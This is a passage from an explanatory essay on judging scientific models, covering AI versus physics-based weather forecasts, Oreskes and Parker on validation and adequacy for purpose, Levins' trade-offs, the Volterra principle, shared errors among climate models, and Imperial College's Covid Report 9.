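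Other tests found the same weakness for record-breaking weather in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several machine-learned models with a leading conventional model, which calculates the weather from physical laws. The conventional model was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020, although most of the machine-learned models did better overall. The machine-learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

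Newer models are much better at forecasting cyclones. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained a Google DeepMind model on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database supplied information about the cyclones' strongest winds, which the weather data are too coarse to capture. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional global model. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were also nearly 4 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

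Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used the Google DeepMind model since 2025. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that the model's forecasts of where storms would go were the most accurate of the season so far, ahead of the Center's own. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that in October the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana.

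Wind strength is still a problem for models without the extra storm data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models on storms from 2025. The better one, FGN, located about 90% of the storms more accurately than the conventional model did, but the two AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. They are right about the kinds of extremes in their data, and the 2025 experiment would suggest adding examples of strong storms as the remedy. But their training data included many of the strongest cyclones on record, so the results don't show how the model would do with a storm stronger than any of them. They also found that conventional models still improve forecasts of wind strength. At longer range, an average of several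 conventional models beat the new model alone.

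## Judging models of complex systems

Forecasters can check a hurricane model against the next storm, but engineers who plan to bury nuclear waste can't wait thousands of years to see where groundwater carries it. By the early 1990s, many of these engineers were calling their computer models "verified" or "validated" because the models matched existing measurements. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true.

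Their main reason is that natural systems are open, so something outside the model can always affect the result. They compare a model to the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains but the speaker goes out because of a death in the family, the statement was incomplete rather than false. Finding the speaker at home would not prove that it was raining, since the speaker might also stay home on a sunny day, and in the same way a model can match the data and still be wrong.

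A model can match observations because its errors cancel. Suppose rain seeps into the ground across a plain and flows underground to a river. The slope of the water table depends on how much rain seeps in, divided by how easily water moves through the rock. A modeller who overestimates both by a factor of two will get the right water level in every well. But water in the model will move through the rock twice as fast as in reality, so a leak that would take 100 years to reach the river will seem to take 50. More measurements of water levels would not reveal the mistake, but measuring the age of the water could.

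Some hydrologists have tested models by adjusting them to fit half of the data and then comparing them with the other half. Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fails this test and the modellers then adjust it again, so they end up using all the data for fitting. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, in several cases because the modellers had fitted them to records too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

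Oreskes and colleagues set a standard for verification that, they acknowledge, no scientific hypothesis meets. Their argument is therefore a good reason to stop calling models verified, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two groundwater models. For that, they recommend describing a model's fit in words such as "good" or "poor" and testing it in a wide variety of conditions.

### Good enough for what?

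The philosopher Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence, but finds it odd to try to confirm a model that everyone knows is partly false. She thinks we should instead ask whether the model is adequate for a purpose. On her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances. Parker's example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level within 48 hours. The model has to represent the coast and the storm well enough, but the predictions will still fail if the forecasters estimate the starting conditions badly and the model amplifies that kind of error. The same model might succeed with a better method of estimating those conditions, and might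 stop working in a different climate.

An accurate model can be wrong for the job. Planners in the Netherlands wanted to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100, and had five years to do it. They needed a model that ran quickly enough to try many policies, so a slower, more detailed one could have served them worse.

Parker's standard may seem to make success too easy, because a modeller whose model fails at one purpose can choose an easier purpose. Oreskes and colleagues raised this problem in 1994 in response to the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, who had suggested that if the data are too uncertain for a model to meet a standard, modellers should replace the standard with one that is more plausible but still acceptable. They asked who decides what is acceptable. Parker's advice could add to the worry. She suggests that when nobody can tell whether a model predicts what will happen,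 we might ask whether it shows what could happen.

Judging a model against a different purpose is harmless as long as people also change what they use it for. A flood model that is accurate to within two metres is adequate for finding out which valleys are at risk, but that gives an engineer no reason to trust it when deciding whether a dyke should be four metres high or five. People may remember that a model passed a test but forget which one, and this risk is greater when those who produce a model or dataset don't know who will use it. Wallis, in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that when the people who generate data are separated from those who use them, adequacy for purpose can fail to be a good way to evaluate the data.

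A model that meets Parker's standard must still get some facts right, which answers the objection that the standard abandons truth. Winsberg and Harvard say that models should aim at adequacy rather than truth, and compare them to subway maps. A map can show a line as orange when the real one isn't, but it shouldn't show two separate stations as one dot, because passengers would try to change trains there. The map has to give them true beliefs about where they can change. Similarly, whether the sea rose above the dangerous level is a matter of fact, and so is whether the forecasters usually get it right. If the purpose is to explain something, the model also has to be right about the main causes. Kermack and McKendrick's curve was adequate for describing the rise and fall of plague deaths in Bombay, but not for explaining why the deaths stopped.

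### Generality, realism and precision

Modellers also need to choose a purpose because one model can't do everything they want. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) imagined an ecologist who tried to include everything relevant. The model would need perhaps 100 equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure, and nobody would understand the answer. Levins concluded that ecologists can't maximise generality, realism and precision at the same time.

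Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring one population carefully to make exact short-term forecasts. Physicists who moved into ecology tended to give up realism, and got exact results from simple equations meant to apply everywhere. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models predicted, for example, that one kind of environment would have more varied populations than another, but not by how much.

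Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised this in 1993. They defined a model as more general if it applies to more real systems, and as more realistic if it takes account of more of the variables known to have an effect. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

Here r is the growth rate and α is the effect of crowding. The second equation includes the first as the case where α is zero, so it covers more populations and is more general. It is also more realistic because it accounts for crowding. Anyone who fills in the numbers can use it to make exact predictions.

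In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) said he had never denied that generality, realism and precision could increase together. A poor model can improve in all three, but a good model eventually can't gain in one without losing some of another. He also objected to treating zero as just another value of α, the crowding term. If the growth rate r is 0.5 and α is −0.0005, the population settles at 1,000. If α is a hundred times closer to zero, the population settles at 100,000, but if α is exactly zero, it grows forever. A biologist who adds crowding to a model therefore has to find out whether it occurs.

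Levins gives the example of a model in which plants need "nutrients", which is vague but true. If a modeller replaces nutrients with zinc and magnesium, the model becomes more detailed but false, because it now implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter.

Orzack and Sober showed that adding a term to a model needn't reduce its generality as they define it. Levins did not prove that every modeller faces a trade-off, and put the burden of proof on those who deny it. But he seems right about practice, because each new parameter has to be measured, and some can't be measured well. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* similarly argues that the best way to handle a related trade-off depends on the context rather than on a strict theoretical limit.

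### Poisoning predators and prey

Since every model contains simplifications, Levins wanted a way to tell whether a result depends on them. His method, now called robustness analysis, is to study the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

The Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey is a standard example. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

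dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = abNP − mP

The prey multiply at a rate r when there are no predators. Each predator catches a fraction a of the prey per year, and b is the number of new predators produced for each prey animal eaten. Predators die at a rate m. Neither population changes if:

P = r/a and N = m/(ab)

There are therefore br/m predators for each prey animal. (The populations usually go up and down in cycles, but their averages over a full cycle equal these values.)

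Now suppose that a farmer uses a poison that kills both species at an extra rate δ. The prey's growth rate falls to r − δ and the predators' death rate rises to m + δ, so the ratio becomes:

P/N = b(r − δ)/(m + δ)

The poison makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger, so it lowers the ratio of predators to prey. This result is called the Volterra principle. For example, let r be 1 per year, m 0.5, a 0.02 and b 0.05. Without poison, the populations average 50 predators and 500 prey. If δ is 0.25, they average 37.5 predators and 750 prey. If the prey are insects that eat crops, the poison leaves the farmer with more pests.

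Vito Volterra developed the model in the 1920s to explain fish catches in the Adriatic. Fishing, like the poison, kills both predators and prey, and it declined during the First World War. At the port of Fiume, sharks and other predatory fish rose from about 12% of the catch in 1914 to 36% in 1918. This fits the principle, although the war may also have changed where the boats went.

One of the model's obvious faults is that the prey would multiply forever without predators. We can correct this by replacing rN with rN(1 − N/K), where K is the largest number of prey the land can feed. If K is 2,000, the same poison raises the prey from 500 to 750 and lowers the predators from 37.5 to 18.75, so the ratio of predators to prey still falls.

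Predators in the model also never get full. We can deal with this and many similar faults at once by letting g be the rate at which the prey multiply before any are killed, and f the number that each predator eats per year. For both populations to stay constant, we need:

(g − δ)N = fP and bf = m + δ

Together these give P/N = b(g − δ)/(m + δ), however f depends on the number of prey. If predators eat more when prey are more common, the poisoned predators need more prey to keep up their numbers. As long as prey don't breed faster when more crowded, P/N must fall.

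*The Robust Volterra Principle* tests the result further with two models that represent individual animals rather than only population totals. Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman consider the principle a prime example of robustness analysis. But Räz argues in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* that we end up with one general model rather than several independent ones. The derivation with f and g supports Räz's view for the versions it covers, since they all give the same formula for the same reason.

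### When models agree because they are related

Orzack and Sober objected that agreement between false models doesn't make their shared result true. If we knew one of the models was true, the result would have to be true too. But we usually know that all of them are false in some way.

Levins replied that the models have a common core, such as the claim that predators live on their prey, and differ in their other assumptions. If the core gives the same result with every plausible set of other assumptions, the result depends only on the core. This is a good answer, but robustness analysis only shows what a result depends on. We still need observations to find out whether the core is true.

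A false core can make many models agree on a false result. All the versions we worked through assume that food limits the number of predators. Suppose instead that there are only 15 territories, each with room for one predator, and that surplus young predators die or leave. If K is 2,000 and the other numbers stay the same, there are 1,400 prey without the poison and 900 with it. Surplus young replace the poisoned predators, so there are still 15 predators. The ratio of predators to prey therefore rises from 1:93 to 1:60. We would not discover this by making more models without territories.

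Data from outside the models are a better test, because they can reveal the effects of a factor that every modeller forgot. Jarillo, Jupke and colleagues used field data, simulations and simple food-web models, and all three supported the rule that predators are more vulnerable to environmental change than prey. This rule concerns the loss of species, not the ratio of predators to prey.

Shared assumptions are a serious problem for climate science, because research groups often build new models from parts of old ones. In 2023, Peter Kuma and colleagues traced the code ancestry of 167 atmosphere and climate models and identified 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar properties, so agreement among 20 models may be much weaker evidence than it would be if they had been built separately.

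Suppose that each of 30 models has two errors in its forecast of warming, one shared by all the models and one its own, each typically about 0.5°C. Averaging the forecasts reduces the separate errors to about 0.09°C, because they tend to cancel, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Someone who looked only at how closely the models agreed would not detect the shared error.

Models should share some assumptions. Every climate model should conserve energy, for example, and if a result follows from that alone, we have good reason to believe it. Agreement between models is misleading when they share a mistake, such as the same wrong treatment of clouds.

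Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) allowed for such mistakes in its fifth report. For a scenario with very high emissions, 90% of the model results for warming by the end of this century were between 2.6 and 4.8°C. The IPCC's experts knew that the models shared biases, so they gave actual warming at least a 66% chance, rather than a 90% chance, of falling in this range.

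In the next generation of models, doubling carbon dioxide produced between 1.8 and 5.6°C of warming, while the IPCC's 2021 report used several kinds of evidence to give a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* discusses how climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables. This applies Parker's standard, since a model that warms too much may still be useful for studying something else.

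### From a model's results to advice

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith use the term "model land" for the imaginary world in which a model's results are simply true. They describe two ways out of it. Forecasters who repeatedly make the same kind of prediction, such as weather forecasters, can measure how often they are wrong. Those who forecast something new or far in the future have to rely partly on expert judgement about how the model differs from the world.

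Nguyen thinks that epidemiologists failed to make this move clearly in March 2020, when a team at Imperial College London published Report 9 on Covid-19. The team simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces. They wrote that without any countermeasures, "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths" in Great Britain. When they varied the basic reproduction number, R0, from 2.0 to 2.6, the predicted total ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. This range shows the effect of one uncertain parameter. It doesn't allow for structural error, such as a missing factor that changes how the disease spreads.

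The government's website warned that the results were not a forecast and depended on the assumptions made. Nguyen replies that officials can't use such a warning because they can't learn from it how far off the numbers might be, or in which direction. He recommends that modellers report what they themselves expect to happen, given the model's faults, and explain how they reached that view. The Imperial team could have widened its ranges or stated how confident it was in them, as the IPCC does.

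This makes the advice more subjective. Anyone can rerun a program and get the same number, but two experts may adjust that number differently. Nguyen answers that modellers already use their judgement when they build a model, and that their adjustments will be easier to criticise if they explain them. He also considers the worry that less precise numbers would have weakened the case for urgent action. He argues that a wide range can still justify acting quickly if even its lower end is alarming.

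Experts' adjustments may also be wrong. Nobody can check the IPCC's 66% against many similar forecasts, and Nguyen grants that people who have spent years on a model may overlook its faults. Modellers should therefore publish the original result next to the adjusted one, so that readers who distrust the adjustment can make their own.

### Four questions about a model

Readers who can't rerun a model can still ask:

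1. What did the modellers leave out that could affect this result?
2. Why did they think it wouldn't matter?
3. What would show that it does matter?
4. Who bears the cost if it does?

We can apply these questions to Report 9. Its main conclusion was that slowing the epidemic would not be enough to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. Nguyen lists several things missing from the model, including care homes, face masks and the difference between essential workers and everyone else. The figure of 510,000 deaths was also based on the assumption that people would not change their behaviour on their own.

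The report didn't go through these omissions one by one, but its main conclusion had a large margin for error. The team calculated that even with the best set of measures for slowing the epidemic, demand for intensive care would be at least eight times what hospitals could provide. If the omissions had doubled that estimate, demand would still have been at least four times capacity.

The number of deaths had no such margin. The team described it as the result of doing nothing, so their question itself excluded voluntary caution. But some people later treated the difference between 510,000 and the actual number of deaths as the number of lives lockdown saved. That assumes nobody would have stayed at home without being told to, but travel records show that many people in Britain had begun to travel less before the Prime Minister announced the lockdown on 23 March.

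By the time the report came out, an outbreak at a nursing home near Seattle had already killed many of its residents. In the following months, about 20,000 more people than usual died in care homes in England and Wales. The model did not include care homes, so it could not have shown officials how to prevent these deaths.

Essential workers were also at risk because the model did not distinguish them from other workers. Under general social distancing, it reduced everyone's contacts at work by a quarter, but many office workers could avoid nearly all such contacts, while nurses and bus drivers could avoid very few. Including essential workers and care homes would probably not have changed the conclusion about hospitals, but officials needed both in the model to decide where to send scarce tests and masks.
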